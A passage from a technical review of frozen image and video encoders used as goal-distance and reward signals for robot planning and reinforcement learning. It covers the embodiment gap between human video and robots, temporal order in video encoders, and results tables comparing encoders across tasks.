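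Nearer targets solve the problem. If the planner aims at the remaining points in the table in turn, each is within reach of the one before, and six plans take the agent to the goal. Planning farther ahead would also work, because with 17 actions the agent could get from −1.5 to 0.625, where *D* is 14.9, lower than at the start.

A different embedding would help too. If the encoder mapped each state to the single number *s*, the distance to the goal would be 2 − *s*, which falls with every forward move. The failure comes from measuring straight-line distance in a space where the route is curved. An ideal VIP distance would avoid this failure because it depends on the number of steps left.

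Zhang and Li found a similar bias towards inaction in JEPA-WM, a trained model that also plans with frozen DINOv2 features. They gave it 32 prepared action sequences for a task in which an arm must reach past a wall. Two of the sequences were the start of an expert's solution, but in 745 of 750 cases the model gave its best score to a sequence that kept the gripper still or moved it at random.

### How far ahead the distance is useful

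To measure this range, Alrasheed and colleagues compared an expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives at many points in successful demonstrations. A target counted as within range if, on average, at most 10 of the random sequences scored better than the expert's. They trained the same type of predictor on five frozen encoders. The range was ten steps for DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2.1, and five for V-JEPA 2 and two other video encoders, VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism. Experts needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks.

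The choice of encoder therefore made some difference, but no encoder's range came close to the length of a typical task. The figures are coarse because the test only used targets 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead, so there was no possible result between five and ten steps. DINOv2 would have reached twenty steps if the limit had been 20 better-scoring alternatives instead of 10. A predictor with 81 times as many parameters predicted more accurately but had the same range, and Euclidean distance did no better than cosine.

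The ranking of the encoders also depended on the test. When the predictions extended all the way to the target, every encoder ranked the expert actions above nearly all the random sequences. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the random sequences with slightly altered expert actions, V-JEPA 2.1 came first, and DINOv2, the best in the original test, came fourth of five.

On BridgeData recordings, predictors trained on that data had a range of zero to five frames, or at most one second. The recordings did not include a check that the robot had succeeded, and a frame differs in length from a simulator step.

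### Longer predictions and nearer targets

Predicting as far ahead as the target restored the ranking. For V-JEPA 2.1 with a target twenty steps ahead, an average of 33% of the random sequences outscored the expert's when the model predicted five steps, and none did when it predicted twenty. With five-step predictions, about 75% outscored the expert's on the drawer-closing task, so the score was actively misleading there.

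Alrasheed and colleagues then used the V-JEPA 2.1 planner to control the robot on the 16 tasks. The planner's goal was an image of the finished task from the same episode.

| Steps predicted | Target | New images | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Final image | No | 23% |
| 5 | Final image | After every step | 30% |
| 30, same computation | Final image | After every step | 47% |
| 30, six times the computation | Final image | After every step | 52% |
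| 5 | Expert's state five steps ahead | After every step | 76% |

Looking farther ahead helped more than new images did, even with the same amount of computation. Both the goal images and the expert states came from the episode the robot was about to attempt, and a user seldom has such images or states. When the goal image came from another attempt, with objects possibly in different places, predicting 30 steps raised success only from 25% to 32% and worsened performance on five of the tasks.

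The expert's states gave the planner much of the solution, but the planner still needed a good predictor. In a smaller comparison, a planner with the same kind of subgoals but an untrained predictor succeeded in 0.8% of episodes. Without an expert, the subgoals have to come from another source.

Liu and colleagues take intermediate goal images from old recordings. Their method searches the recordings for a stretch whose first image resembles the current image and whose last resembles the goal image. The planner then uses the image five actions into that stretch as its next goal. They tested the method on four simulated tasks with goals 100 to 150 actions away. The encoder and predictor came from LeWorldModel, which trains both on data from each task.

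With the same models and search, using nearer targets instead of the final goal raised average success from 9.2% to 59.8%. Two rounds of search towards a nearer target beat 30 rounds towards the final goal on every task. The agents' behaviour also matched the theory. In Push-T, all 89 successful runs moved away from the goal at some point, by at least half the margin that counts as success. Of the 125 runs that failed with the final goal as target, 100 had come to a standstill.

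Much of this gain comes from the recordings. Replaying the actions from the best-matching recording succeeded in 83.0% of episodes on average, more than the planner did. Planning worked better when the recorded actions no longer fitted the situation. After a disturbance at the start of Push-T, the planner succeeded in 64.8% of episodes and replay in 18.0%. The method trains nothing new, but it needs thousands of recordings from the task, so it isn't strictly zero-shot.

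### Frozen features and features trained on the task

LeWorldModel, which trains its features on the task, can also be roughly compared with DINO-WM, which uses frozen features. On Push-T with nearby goals, Liu and colleagues measured a 92.0% success rate for LeWorldModel using its own evaluation program. Zhang and Li measured 68.8% for DINO-WM with the same tolerances for position and angle.

The gap of 23 points can't be attributed to the encoders alone, because the systems and tests differed in several other ways:

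- **Time:** LeWorldModel had 50 actions to reach a goal 24 actions away and could stop as soon as it succeeded. DINO-WM had exactly 30 actions, and only its final position counted, so an agent that reached the goal and then drifted off it failed.
- **Input and embedding:** LeWorldModel compares one vector of 192 numbers per image. DINO-WM compares whole grids of patch embeddings and also uses the agent's physical state.
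- **Predictor:** LeWorldModel trains its predictor together with the encoder, so the embeddings can adjust to become easier to predict. DINO-WM's predictor has to work with features that never change.

A fair test would keep the predictor, planner and episodes the same and change only the encoder. Alrasheed and colleagues did this for their five encoders, but all five were frozen.

Training on the task also requires enough data. LeWorldModel's Push-T recordings include more than 16,000 episodes. When Ma and colleagues trained VIP from scratch on only the recordings for each of their real-robot tasks, the resulting policies failed every trial, and the robot's safety system stopped almost all of the trials.

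Training the encoder on the task does not remove the problem of distant goals. LeWorldModel's encoder was trained only on Push-T, yet the model's own planner succeeded in only 7.0% of Push-T episodes when the goal image was 140 actions away. The planner still compared short-term predictions with a distant final image.

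## Encoders trained on human video and applied to robots

In most of the experiments with goal images, the image showed the same robot that was performing the task. Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation, because they tested VIP only with goal images from the robot's own surroundings. VIP, R3M and LIV, however, learned from video of people. The embodiment gap is the difference between the human hands in that video and the robot that the encoder later scores.

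The gap can cause two opposite errors. The encoder may not represent a gripper as similar to a hand, so the score stays flat while the gripper approaches an object. Or it may represent the two as similar and give a high score just because the gripper is where a hand would be, as may have happened with the untouched door in Fu and colleagues' Meta-World tests.

### Hands in the training footage

Ego4D has more than 3,500 hours of video from over 70 locations, according to Nair and colleagues. It shows people cooking, assembling objects and socialising, and each clip has a written description. For VIP, Ma and colleagues used a part of it with about 72,000 short clips and 4.3 million frames. LIV's training video, EPIC-Kitchens, covers only household kitchens and has 90,000 segments, 20 million frames and 20,000 different descriptions. Both collections are first-person video, so the camera wearer's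 hands are often large in the picture.

Nair and colleagues chose human video because robot recordings at the time covered few tasks and environments. They acknowledged that human bodies differ from most robots, but noted that earlier researchers had still learned useful rewards from such video.

VIP's loss favors an encoder that represents the hand. Suppose a person takes 60 frames to shut a drawer, and the hand takes the first 30 to reach it. With VIP's discount of 0.98, the ideal distance to the last frame is 35.1 at the start and 22.7 when the hand touches the drawer. The distance therefore falls by about 35% before the drawer moves. Apart from small camera movements, only the hand changes during those frames, so an encoder that ignored hands could not fit this drop.

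Reaching for the drawer is progress, so it should raise the score. But people who reach for a drawer in such videos usually go on to move it. The videos seldom show a hand completing the whole movement while the drawer stays open, so training on them does little to teach an encoder that the drawer matters more than the hand.

### An arm in the place of a hand

Suppose a robot has to slide a pot from the left burner of a stove to the right one. The user's goal image shows a person's hand holding the pot on the right burner. An encoder describes each image with three numbers: how strongly a hand appears at the right burner (the robot's gripper counts as a hand), whether the pot is there, and what the rest of the kitchen looks like. The goal image gets (2, 1, 2).

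| Frame | Embedding | Similarity to goal | Similarity with hand and arm erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm away, pot on the left | (0, 0, 2) | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Arm at the right burner, pot still on the left | (2, 0, 2) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Pot on the right, arm withdrawn | (0, 1, 2) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Pot on the right, gripper on the handle | (2, 1, 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Moving the empty gripper to the right burner raises the score from 0.67 to 0.94, although the pot hasn't moved. A finished task with the arm withdrawn scores only 0.75. The scores in the last column are computed with the first number set to zero in every frame and in the goal image, so they compare only the pot and the kitchen.

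To check for this error, a researcher can have the robot mime the task, making the full movement without gripping the pot. If the score rises about as much as in a real run, it tracks the arm's movement. A mimed run alone doesn't show that human video caused the problem, because a goal image showing the robot's own gripper could produce the same rise. To test whether human video is the cause, a researcher could photograph the pot in its final position with a hand, with a gripper and with neither, then score the same runs against all three pictures.

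Liang and colleagues collected natural examples of mimed behaviour, such as a robot wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. They added other failures, such as a wrong object or destination, and counted how many failed runs scored at least as high as the median completed run. Few did with Robometer or GPT-6.1 Sol, but half or more did with TOPReward and VLAC-8B. VLAC's training data mixes human and robot video, so adding robots to the data does not guarantee that a model's scores will reflect the effect of a movement. However, none of these models is a frozen similarity score.

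In a related check on VIP, Ma and colleagues measured separately how far the simulated kitchen robot and the objects were from their positions in the goal image as the planner controlled the robot. With VIP, both errors fell across a range of tasks and camera views. A planner that just matched the arm's pose would have reduced only the robot's error. With several other encoders, the robot's error rose on average. The goal images showed the same robot, so this result does not cover goal images that show a human.

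### Bodies that the encoder has not seen

In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct experiments on changing the agent's body. They trained encoders on the task itself, so their main results concern adaptation, not strict zero-shot use. Four agents with different bodies each had to sweep three pieces of debris into a target zone in a flat simulated world. The bodies were a short, a medium and a long stick, and a round gripper with two arms. The long stick could sweep everything at once and took 48 steps on average, while the gripper took 111.

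For each body, Zakka and colleagues trained an encoder on 1,000 successful demonstrations by each of the other three. They then trained the held-out agent with only the encoder's reward:

$$r(s)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\|\phi(s)-g\|^2$$

Here φ(*s*) is the embedding of the current image, *g* is the average embedding of the demonstrations' last frames, and κ sets the scale. The goal therefore came entirely from images of bodies other than the agent's own. As in Fu and colleagues' tests, the agent used images only to compute its reward, not as input to its policy.

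The encoder learned by matching moments in different videos. For frame *t* of one video, with embedding *u*ₜ, the method forms a weighted average of the embeddings *v*ₖ in a second video, with most weight on the closest:

$$\tilde v=\sum_k \alpha_k v_k,\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{e^{-\|u_t-v_k\|^2}}{\sum_m e^{-\|u_t-v_m\|^2}}$$

It then matches this average back to the first video in the same way and computes the expected frame number μ. The loss is (μ − *t*)², so if the match for frame 20 leads back to frame 26, the loss is 36. The amount of debris in the zone helps find the right frame because it changes in a similar way for every body, while an agent's shape is no help because it stays the same throughout its video.

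The held-out agents learned much better from this reward than from three other rewards trained on the same demonstrations. One of these used a time-contrastive loss, related to the one in R3M, which orders frames within each video and never compares videos of different bodies. The encoder apparently benefited from having to match videos of different bodies, as well as from seeing them. With this reward, the agents learned at least as quickly as with the true reward, which was the share of debris in the zone.

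Zakka and colleagues also tried a frozen encoder, SimCLR, which was trained on ImageNet by self-supervision, and it did less well. It worked fairly well for the long stick, for which the task is easiest, and poorly for the medium stick. They describe the results in the same terms whether the demonstrations came from the agent's own body or from others, so a change of body can't fully explain the poor result.

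In a second experiment, an encoder trained only on real video of people pushing an object supplied the reward for a simulated robot arm learning the same task. The arm learned faster than with the task's sparse reward alone, and faster than with an earlier method that needed people to pair human and robot frames. The reward worked even though the arm differed from a human body and the images were simulated rather than real, but the encoder had again been trained on the task.

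In one example from Zakka and colleagues, a simulated arm that should have opened a drawer collided with it instead. The true reward stayed at zero, but the learned reward rose because the arm had moved towards the drawer. They regard this partial credit as helpful guidance, and early in learning it may well be, but it becomes a problem if the agent can collect most of the reward without opening the drawer. Their matching loss does not prevent this, because the position of a hand or gripper can also help to match moments in two videos. The demonstrations contained only successes, so training never required the encoder to distinguish a well-placed arm from a completed task.

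*XIRL*'s goal embedding is the average of the demonstrations' last-frame embeddings, and this average represents the goal only if the demonstrations finish the task. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) studies the case where some of them don't.

Zakka and colleagues also filmed 93 real demonstrations with a fixed camera. People moved five pens into one cup and then into another, using nine variants of hand or tool, including bare hands, ski gloves, tongs and tweezers. The task took about 11 seconds with a five-fingered hand and 38 with a pair of clamps. In one example, a hand that left the pens in the first cup ended with roughly half the reward of a completed attempt. In another, a grabber that dropped the pens outside the second cup got a low reward. Here the encoder had trained on all nine variants,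 so these examples show that it can score many kinds of hand and tool, but not that it can score one it hasn't seen.

### The same encoder on human and robot recordings

The evidence on frozen encoders is less controlled. *LIV* plots the distance to the goal over time for human and robot videos that were not in its training data. In the selected human examples, the distance to both image and text goals fell as the person worked. It also fell in several robot examples, and the corresponding curves for CLIP were much noisier. The encoder had not trained on robot video, so some of what it learned from human video must have carried over.

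In one recording, a robot had to put a hat on a bottle, and both distances rose for a while in the middle. The LIV researchers found that the robot had lifted the hat unnecessarily high, and took the rise as a sign that the score had detected a poor action. But a raised arm also makes the picture look less like the final frame, even if the arm holds nothing. In other recordings, a robot performs an action and then its opposite, such as opening a fridge and then closing it. The score for the sentence about the first action and the score for the final image moved in opposite directions, as they should. But a gripper holding a fridge handle moves with the door, so a score that followed only the gripper might have done the same.

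The robot recordings also include failures, where the distance to the sentence did not track progress on the task. The LIV researchers suggest that the camera angle, the body, the wording or the size of the network could be responsible, but they did not test these separately. On their own robot's fruit-sorting tasks, image goals gave reasonable curves and text goals did not. The embodiment gap may partly explain this difference, because a goal image from the robot's recording already contains the arm, while LIV learned to associate sentences with frames that show human hands. It cannot be the only cause, since the distance to text was also less smooth in the human videos.

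Ma and colleagues also measured the share of steps on which the distance to the last frame grew in human video from Ego4D. For most encoders, this share was lower on robot video than on human video, whereas it should have been higher if the encoders handled robots worse. MoCo, which was trained on photographs and not on video of people, went from 39.8% on Ego4D to 38.0% on the robot. VIP's share also fell, but R3M's did not, although both were trained on Ego4D. The comparison is uneven because every robot recording shows one complete task, while a 50-frame stretch of Ego4D may end in the middle of an activity.

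| Comparison | Other changes besides the body | Encoder trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Zakka and colleagues, held-out simulated agents | Strategy and speed | Yes |
| Zakka and colleagues, human video to simulated arm | Real images to simulated ones | Yes |
| *LIV*, kitchen video and robot video | Camera, scene, objects and wording | No |
| Ma and colleagues, Ego4D and robot video | Camera, scene and completeness of the task | No |

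The tests that best isolate the effect of switching from a human body to a robot's use encoders trained on the task, while tests of frozen encoders change several things at once. A cleaner test of a frozen encoder would film a person and a robot moving the same pot on the same stove with the same fixed camera, then score each recording against the final frames of both.

Keeping the camera fixed matters because a change of view alone can alter scores. Liang and colleagues filmed each robot run with several cameras. For models that take more than one view, choosing a different camera as the main one changed the predicted direction of progress more often than rerunning the model did. The robot and its behaviour were the same in every view, so the robot's body could not have caused this effect. An encoder trained on video from head-mounted cameras is subject to the same kind of change whenever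 it scores images from a camera on a tripod.

### Erasing or repainting the arm

Editing the images is another way to hold everything but the body constant. One option is to erase the hand from the goal image and the arm from each frame, as in the last column of the pot example. A plain grey mask isn't enough, because its outline still shows where the arm is. Filling the area with background avoids this but requires guessing what the arm hides, which may include the pot. Erasing the arm also removes useful information about reaching and grasping, so the score wouldn't change until the pot moved.

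The other option is to replace the human in the video with a robot. Zakka and colleagues describe an earlier system by Smith and colleagues (2019) that translates video of people into robot images pixel by pixel and builds a reward from those images. This keeps information about the approach, but the translation network needs training on both kinds of image. It also doesn't address the mimed run, because if the translated goal image shows a gripper on the pot, a robot that moves its empty gripper there still matches much of the image.

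Some newer reward models measure progress on the objects instead. Liang and colleagues' survey includes one, SPARTA, that bases its score on tracked object masks. In the pot example, this would mean comparing only the second number. SPARTA needs a tracker that can find the pot while the arm partly covers it, but it would give a mimed run a low score.

### Whether the footage has to show people

In 2022, human video looked valuable for training encoders that serve as input to a policy. In the imitation tests of Ma and colleagues, VIP and R3M beat the encoders trained on photographs or captioned images. So did a reduced version of VIP and a version of R3M without language. Both were trained on Ego4D and succeeded in just over 51% of attempts. Ma and colleagues suggest that the training data may largely determine results on this kind of test. But the encoders trained on video also had different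 training objectives from those trained on images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the footage.

Dasari and colleagues (2023), in *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training*, focused on training data and found that older computer vision collections, including ImageNet, were surprisingly competitive with first-person video. The kind of images mattered more than their number. Kinetics and 100 Days of Hands, which also show people, were competitive too, so the result is stronger evidence that first-person footage is unnecessary than that footage of people is. The study used encoders as inputs to a policy, which can learn to ignore a hand-like feature that a measure of distance to a goal would include.

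Training on human video is not enough by itself to make an encoder's distances a good measure of progress. Encoders that Ma and colleagues retrained on Ego4D with standard objectives still gave poor rewards. *LIV*, whose training started from CLIP's weights, provides some evidence that human video can help. On six simulated Meta-World tasks, a planner given text goals succeeded in 29.7% of attempts with the frozen LIV encoder and 18.2% with CLIP. In Franka Kitchen, the rates were only 1.3% and 0%. LIV's added training changed both the data and the objective, so either could explain its gain over CLIP.

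R3M's separate language score did better in the kitchen, at 8.8%, but its success didn't depend on the correct instructions. In the LIV paper's test with random instructions, the success rate rose to 12.1%. R3M had learned to give higher scores to later frames, which usually differ more from the first frame, so its score rose with any visible change. The planner started with the gripper near the right object, where almost any large change could complete the task.

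VIP's loss requires video of purposeful behaviour, but the behaviour need not be human. Nair and colleagues chose human video because varied robot recordings were scarce, and that shortage has eased. Liang and colleagues describe a training collection for Robometer with more than a million recordings from 21 robot platforms, including failed attempts. Training one encoder with VIP's loss on such recordings and another on an equal amount of human video, then scoring the same mimed and real runs with both, would show how much of the error comes from the hands.

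## Video encoders for goals that unfold over time

If a robot has to open a drawer and close it again, the last frame looks the same as the first, so scoring single frames with an encoder can't reveal whether the robot did anything. A single frame of a spoon in a pot also doesn't show whether the robot is stirring, or whether it added the oil before the salt. A humanoid shown in mid-stride could be running or holding a pose.

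Adding up the scores of many frames doesn't help. If an agent receives each frame's similarity to the goal as its reward, its undiscounted total for an episode is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} s(o_t,g)$$

and this sum is the same for any order of the frames. A clip of a drawer closing gets the same total as the same clip played backwards. If the agent instead receives the change in score at each step, the total depends only on the first and last frames, so opening and closing the drawer earns as much as standing still. An agent rewarded for its similarity to "a robot running" does best to find the pose with the highest score and hold it.

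One way round this is to divide the task into stages, each with its own goal, as Ateş and colleagues did for grasping. This works for the drawer if something reliably signals when to switch goals, but a runner would need a new goal several times a second. A video encoder instead turns a whole clip into one embedding, which a program compares with the embedding of a sentence or a demonstration clip.

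### One reward per episode

Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, used such a comparison as an agent's reward. Their frozen encoder, S3D, had learned from HowTo100M, a collection of captioned clips of people doing everyday things, with no robots. The agent acts for 128 steps, and the program reduces the recording to 32 frames, the clip length S3D expects. With **z**ᵛ for the clip's embedding and **z**ᵈ for the goal's, the reward is

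$$r_t=\begin{cases}0, & t<T\\ \mathbf{z}^d\cdot\mathbf{z}^v, & t=T\end{cases}$$

This is a plain dot product, so a clip can also score higher because its embedding is longer.

The reward arrives only at the end of the clip. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward at the end of 128 steps is worth only 0.99¹²⁷ ≈ 0.28 as much at the first step. A single score for the whole clip also makes it harder to tell which actions helped. If a robot shuts the drawer and then knocks over a cup, the clip might score 12 instead of the usual 15. The lower score counts against both actions, and the agent needs many more episodes to learn which was the mistake. A million steps produce about 7,800 of these scores, compared with a million if the program scores every frame. Shorter clips would give earlier and more specific rewards, but a clip has to be long enough to show the drawer both opening and closing.

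In Meta-World, agents learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button from sentences such as "robot closing green drawer". They completed the tasks without training on the true reward, and received more than twice as much true reward as agents trained by two imitation methods, GAIL and AIRL. Those methods normally need many demonstrations and had only one, so they were easy to beat. The drawer result is still striking, because Fu and colleagues' similarity-only agents never closed a drawer in Meta-World. The two experiments differed in encoder, learning algorithm and reward timing, so the reason for the different results is unclear.

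S3D's embeddings matched the look of Franka Kitchen less well, so Sontakke and colleagues specified the goal there with a video of one demonstration in the same kitchen. Agents learned to move a kettle and to open a sliding cabinet and a hinged one, but they also copied the style of the demonstration. In the hinged-cabinet video, the robot twirled its wrist. The agent missed the handle, twirled its wrist too, and pushed the door open near the hinge. S3D's embedding therefore contains information about movement, which is a drawback for a user who only cares whether the cabinet is open.

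Videos from outside the simulator also worked as goals. These were animations of a hand pressing a button and opening a drawer, and a phone video of a person opening a fridge. But with these videos or sentences as goals, the arm sometimes reached the object and got no further. In the Meta-World experiments, Sontakke and colleagues followed the similarity phase with training on the true reward. For two harder tasks, pushing a coffee cup and opening a tap, they instead fine-tuned the agents on one demonstration with recorded actions, which turned partial successes into complete ones.

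They also used the true reward to choose the best saved copy of each agent, whereas Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP's score. So even the figures for agents "before fine-tuning" depend on the true reward, which a user would not normally have.

The last frame is enough to show success in all of these tasks, because it shows whether the drawer is shut or the cabinet is open. Sontakke and colleagues gave CLIP only the last frame and found that it provided no useful signal, which they attribute to the missing information about movement. But the two encoders also had different training data, and CLIP's goal was a sentence, while the best S3D agents in the comparison had a video demonstration.

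### Moving and static tasks for a humanoid

Running is a better test, because no single pose fulfils the goal. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared video and image similarity on nine tasks for a simulated humanoid. Four required locomotion, and five required getting into or holding a posture. Every agent also received the task's hand-written reward at each step.

Their method, MVR, avoids the delay by learning a score for individual states:

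1. It films one episode in nine, each time from one of four directions chosen at random.
2. ViCLIP, a frozen video encoder, compares clips of 64 frames with a sentence such as "a humanoid robot running".
3. A small network *f* learns to score the robot's physical state, so that its average over a clip is higher for clips that ViCLIP scores higher.
4. At every step, the agent receives a reward based on *f*, without any new video.

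With σ for the logistic function, this reward is

$$r(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\log\sigma\big(f(s)-f(s')\big)\big]$$

where *s*′ comes from the ten highest-scoring sequences so far.

The average in step 3 is the same for any order of the states, so *f* can't reward a particular order. It can reflect what ViCLIP detects in a movement only if single states reveal it, for example through joint speeds. The reward rises with *f*(*s*), so there is still one best state to hold, as with CLIP. In the running task, the hand-written reward for forward speed gives the agent a reason to keep moving. Luo and colleagues argue that the similarity term falls to zero as the agent comes to match its best clips, but the formula gives log ½ ≈ −0.69 if all states score the same.

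The comparison with single images uses a CLIP model with 986 million parameters, chosen "to match the model size" of ViCLIP, which has 428 million. The CLIP model is more than twice as large, so encoder size can't explain ViCLIP's better results. The table gives average returns over three random seeds, out of a maximum of 1,000. The RoboCLIP agents here use ViCLIP instead of S3D.

| Task | Task reward only | With CLIP, single images | With RoboCLIP | With MVR |
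|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 511 | 535 | 737 | 927 |
| Run | 648 | 15 | 501 | 749 |
| Climb stairs | 283 | 45 | 211 | 209 |
| Cross slopes | 515 | 163 | 494 | 735 |
| Stand | 577 | 729 | 850 | 919 |
| Sit, fixed chair | 822 | 294 | 554 | 861 |
| Sit, movable chair | 512 | 323 | 559 | 757 |
| Balance, fixed pivot | 257 | 654 | 216 | 300 |
| Balance, moving pivot | 92 | 107 | 97 | 96 |

Adding CLIP's similarity reduced the return for running from 648 to 15, as expected if the agent held a pose. But it also reduced the return for sitting on a fixed chair from 822 to 294, and that task consists of holding a pose, so something else must have hurt these agents. Luo and colleagues had changed the original CLIP method by fitting a network to scores from occasional episodes, and they added the network's output to the task reward without MVR's formula.

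MVR improved on the task reward in three of the four moving tasks and all five static ones, so its benefit isn't specific to movement. The results vary widely between seeds (the standard deviation for walking with the task reward alone was 299), so any single row is weak evidence. RoboCLIP's late reward added almost nothing. Its agents averaged 486 on the moving tasks and 455 on the static ones, compared with 489 and 452 for the task reward alone.

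MVR's video similarity term could not replace the task reward. Agents trained on that term alone reached returns of 1.5 for running, 7.7 for standing and 2.6 for sitting on the movable chair. On the chair task, ViCLIP's raw similarity could still be used to rank finished attempts, since it had a correlation of 0.91 with success across 100 recorded attempts.

The differences on ten Meta-World tasks were smaller. Average success over five seeds per task was 54% with MVR, 51% with RoboCLIP, 47% with CLIP and 44% with the task reward alone.

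### Failures compared with the agent's own successes

A video encoder can also be used to compare an agent's attempts with one another. In *SRPO*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model, a network that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs robot movements. After learning from one demonstration per task, the model succeeded in 48.9% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They encode whole attempts with V-JEPA 2, without fine-tuning it, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-arm planner built on that encoder, scores single goal images.

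After each batch of attempts, the method groups the embeddings of the successful ones into clusters, since a task may have several solutions. For each failed attempt it measures *d*, the squared distance to the nearest cluster centre. A success earns 1 and a failure earns

$$0.8\,\sigma\!\left(-\frac{d-\bar d}{\sigma_d}\right)$$

where $\bar d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances of all failed attempts. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the text makes clear that smaller distances earn more.) A failure at the average distance earns 0.4, and one that is a standard deviation closer earns 0.58. The scale is relative, so a typical failure earns about 0.4 even if every failed attempt in the batch was hopeless.

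This method measures how closely a failed attempt resembles the agent's own successes rather than how close it comes to a stated goal. The simulator decides which attempts succeeded. If the agent has never completed a task, the method can't measure progress on it because there is no success to compare with. Each attempt still gets only one reward, so the credit problem remains.

Success on LIBERO rose to 99.2% after 59 to 219 training steps for each group of tasks. Two earlier methods that reward only success reached 96.9% and 98.0%, so most of these tasks can be learned without the distance. Learning stalled at about 85% when Fei and colleagues replaced V-JEPA 2 with ImageBind, a general-purpose encoder. When they kept V-JEPA 2 but replaced the agent's own successes with 50 fixed expert recordings per task, training took about 1.4 times as many steps and ended at a lower success rate.

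They report a value-order correlation of 0.998 on 700 successful recordings, compared with 0.957 for ImageBind. This test is close to circular, because each curve compares increasingly long opening segments of a recording with the whole recording. They had also selected recordings in which the robot advanced steadily.

### Clips played backwards

An encoder must represent the order of events to distinguish opening from closing. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned encoders still gave high scores to reversed and reordered recordings. Researchers usually test whether a frozen encoder represents order by training a small classifier, called a probe, to tell forward clips from reversed ones using only the encoder's output.

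In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on clips of people handling objects and tested them on events that can't naturally run backwards. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Source of the judgement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 89.2% |
| V-JEPA, largest version tested | 88.8% |
| InternVideo2, before training with text | 81.1% |
| InternVideo2, after training with text | 49.5% |
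| DINOv2 | 50.0% |

The result for DINOv2 follows from the design of the test. DINOv2 encodes each frame separately, and the probe, as Han and colleagues describe it, pools the embeddings without using their order. The probe therefore gives the same output for a clip and its reversal. The image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, reached only 50.7% on this test. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), a probe that received the frame embeddings in sequence reached 73.1% with this model's encoder. Ordinary frame embeddings can thus reveal the direction of time if the method that reads them keeps their order.

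InternVideo2's drop is more worrying because training with text lets a user state the goal as a sentence. ViCLIP, the encoder MVR uses, also did poorly in *V-JEPA-LM* (2026). Probes for the direction of time were 56.9% accurate with ViCLIP, 65.3% with the image encoder SigLIP and 80.8% with V-JEPA. This gives little reason to trust ViCLIP's similarity scores for a goal like "open the drawer, then close it".

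A probe can find information that has little influence on similarity, so two embeddings can have a similarity close to 1 even when one has lost nearly everything a classifier needs to recognise the action. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, trained classifiers on several frozen encoders to name the action in a clip, then removed many patches from the test clips. With VideoPrism, whose training includes matching videos with text, the embeddings kept a similarity above 0.98 to those of the intact clips, but the classifier named only 2.7% of the actions correctly. With V-JEPA 2.1, the classifier named 46.1% correctly. When they reversed the clips instead, the V-JEPA classifiers were the most likely to switch to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling, and V-JEPA scored nine times as high as VideoPrism on their measure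 of such switches.

V-JEPA is pretrained without text, so a frozen V-JEPA encoder can take a demonstration as its goal but not a sentence. The text-trained encoders in these tests accept sentences but represent direction poorly. So none of the frozen encoders tested is a good option for a user who wants to describe an ordered task in words.

Video models that generate text can also work out the order of frames inside the language model, so their results don't establish whether similarity scores reflect that order. In *Causality Matters* (2025), reversing the codes that mark each frame's position lowered the probability of the right answer by less than 2%, while reversing the frames lowered it far more. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) reports that one model relied on the position codes and another, Qwen3-VL, on the frames.

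### Order, more frames or more views

The simplest way to test whether frame order matters would be to shuffle the frames of an agent's clips before scoring them, which keeps the number of frames the same. Sontakke, Luo, Fei and their colleagues do not report training any agents on scores from shuffled clips. Luo and colleagues' ablations of MVR, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, come closest to separating the possible causes.

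Using four camera directions instead of one raised the return by 96 to 98 points for running, crossing slopes and sitting on the movable chair, but made little difference for standing. Much of this gain seems to come from avoiding a bad camera angle. For running, agents trained with only the camera at 180° reached 875, compared with 749 for random directions and 568 for only the camera at 270°. Showing ViCLIP all four views of an episode together gave 673, close to the 648 for the task reward alone, so more visual information in each comparison was not enough to raise the return much.

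Luo and colleagues also tested MVR with single images instead of clips and reported lower performance. This supports using several frames, but they also had to switch from ViCLIP to CLIP, which was trained on different data. The choice of video encoder mattered less. MVR scored 794 for running and 697 on the slopes with S3D, compared with 749 and 735 with ViCLIP.

Several frames can help an encoder distinguish running from a frozen pose even if it ignores their order, because the left leg is forward in some frames and the right leg in others. Order matters for a goal such as opening a drawer and then closing it, because closing it and then opening it can produce nearly the same set of frames.

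## Adapting the encoder with a little task data

A frozen V-JEPA encoder represents the order of events well but can't take a sentence as its goal. A small trained network can connect its embeddings to those of a text encoder, but this counts as adaptation. Depending on the method, adaptation requires the user to supply anything from a new wording of the goal to thousands of labelled recordings.

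A little training can help because a frozen model often contains information that its similarity scores don't show, such as the task's phase in Kim and colleagues' kitchen recordings. But layers added after the encoder can't separate two frames that have the same embedding.

The simplest change is to reword the goal. Fu and colleagues compared three text goals on each of two Meta-World tasks. For the drawer-opening task, the goals were "None", "Open a drawer." and a longer sentence that mentioned the white handle and the green drawer. Agents learned faster with the detailed sentence and usually did poorly with "None", though these agents also had the trained layers described below. A user without examples to test on has to guess which wording will help.

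### Symmetry and smoothness

Structure-aware fine-tuning (SAFT), by Koussios and colleagues, uses unlabelled experience, but the user has to name a regularity that the true reward obeys, such as a symmetry. CLIP's text encoder and the original weights of its image encoder stay frozen. Training adjusts low-rank adapters, which are small matrices inside the image encoder with 180,000 parameters in total, or 0.2% of the model. After each batch of the agent's attempts, SAFT updates the adapters once, using one of two losses.

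The invariance loss compares the score *r* of an image *o* with the scores of other images:

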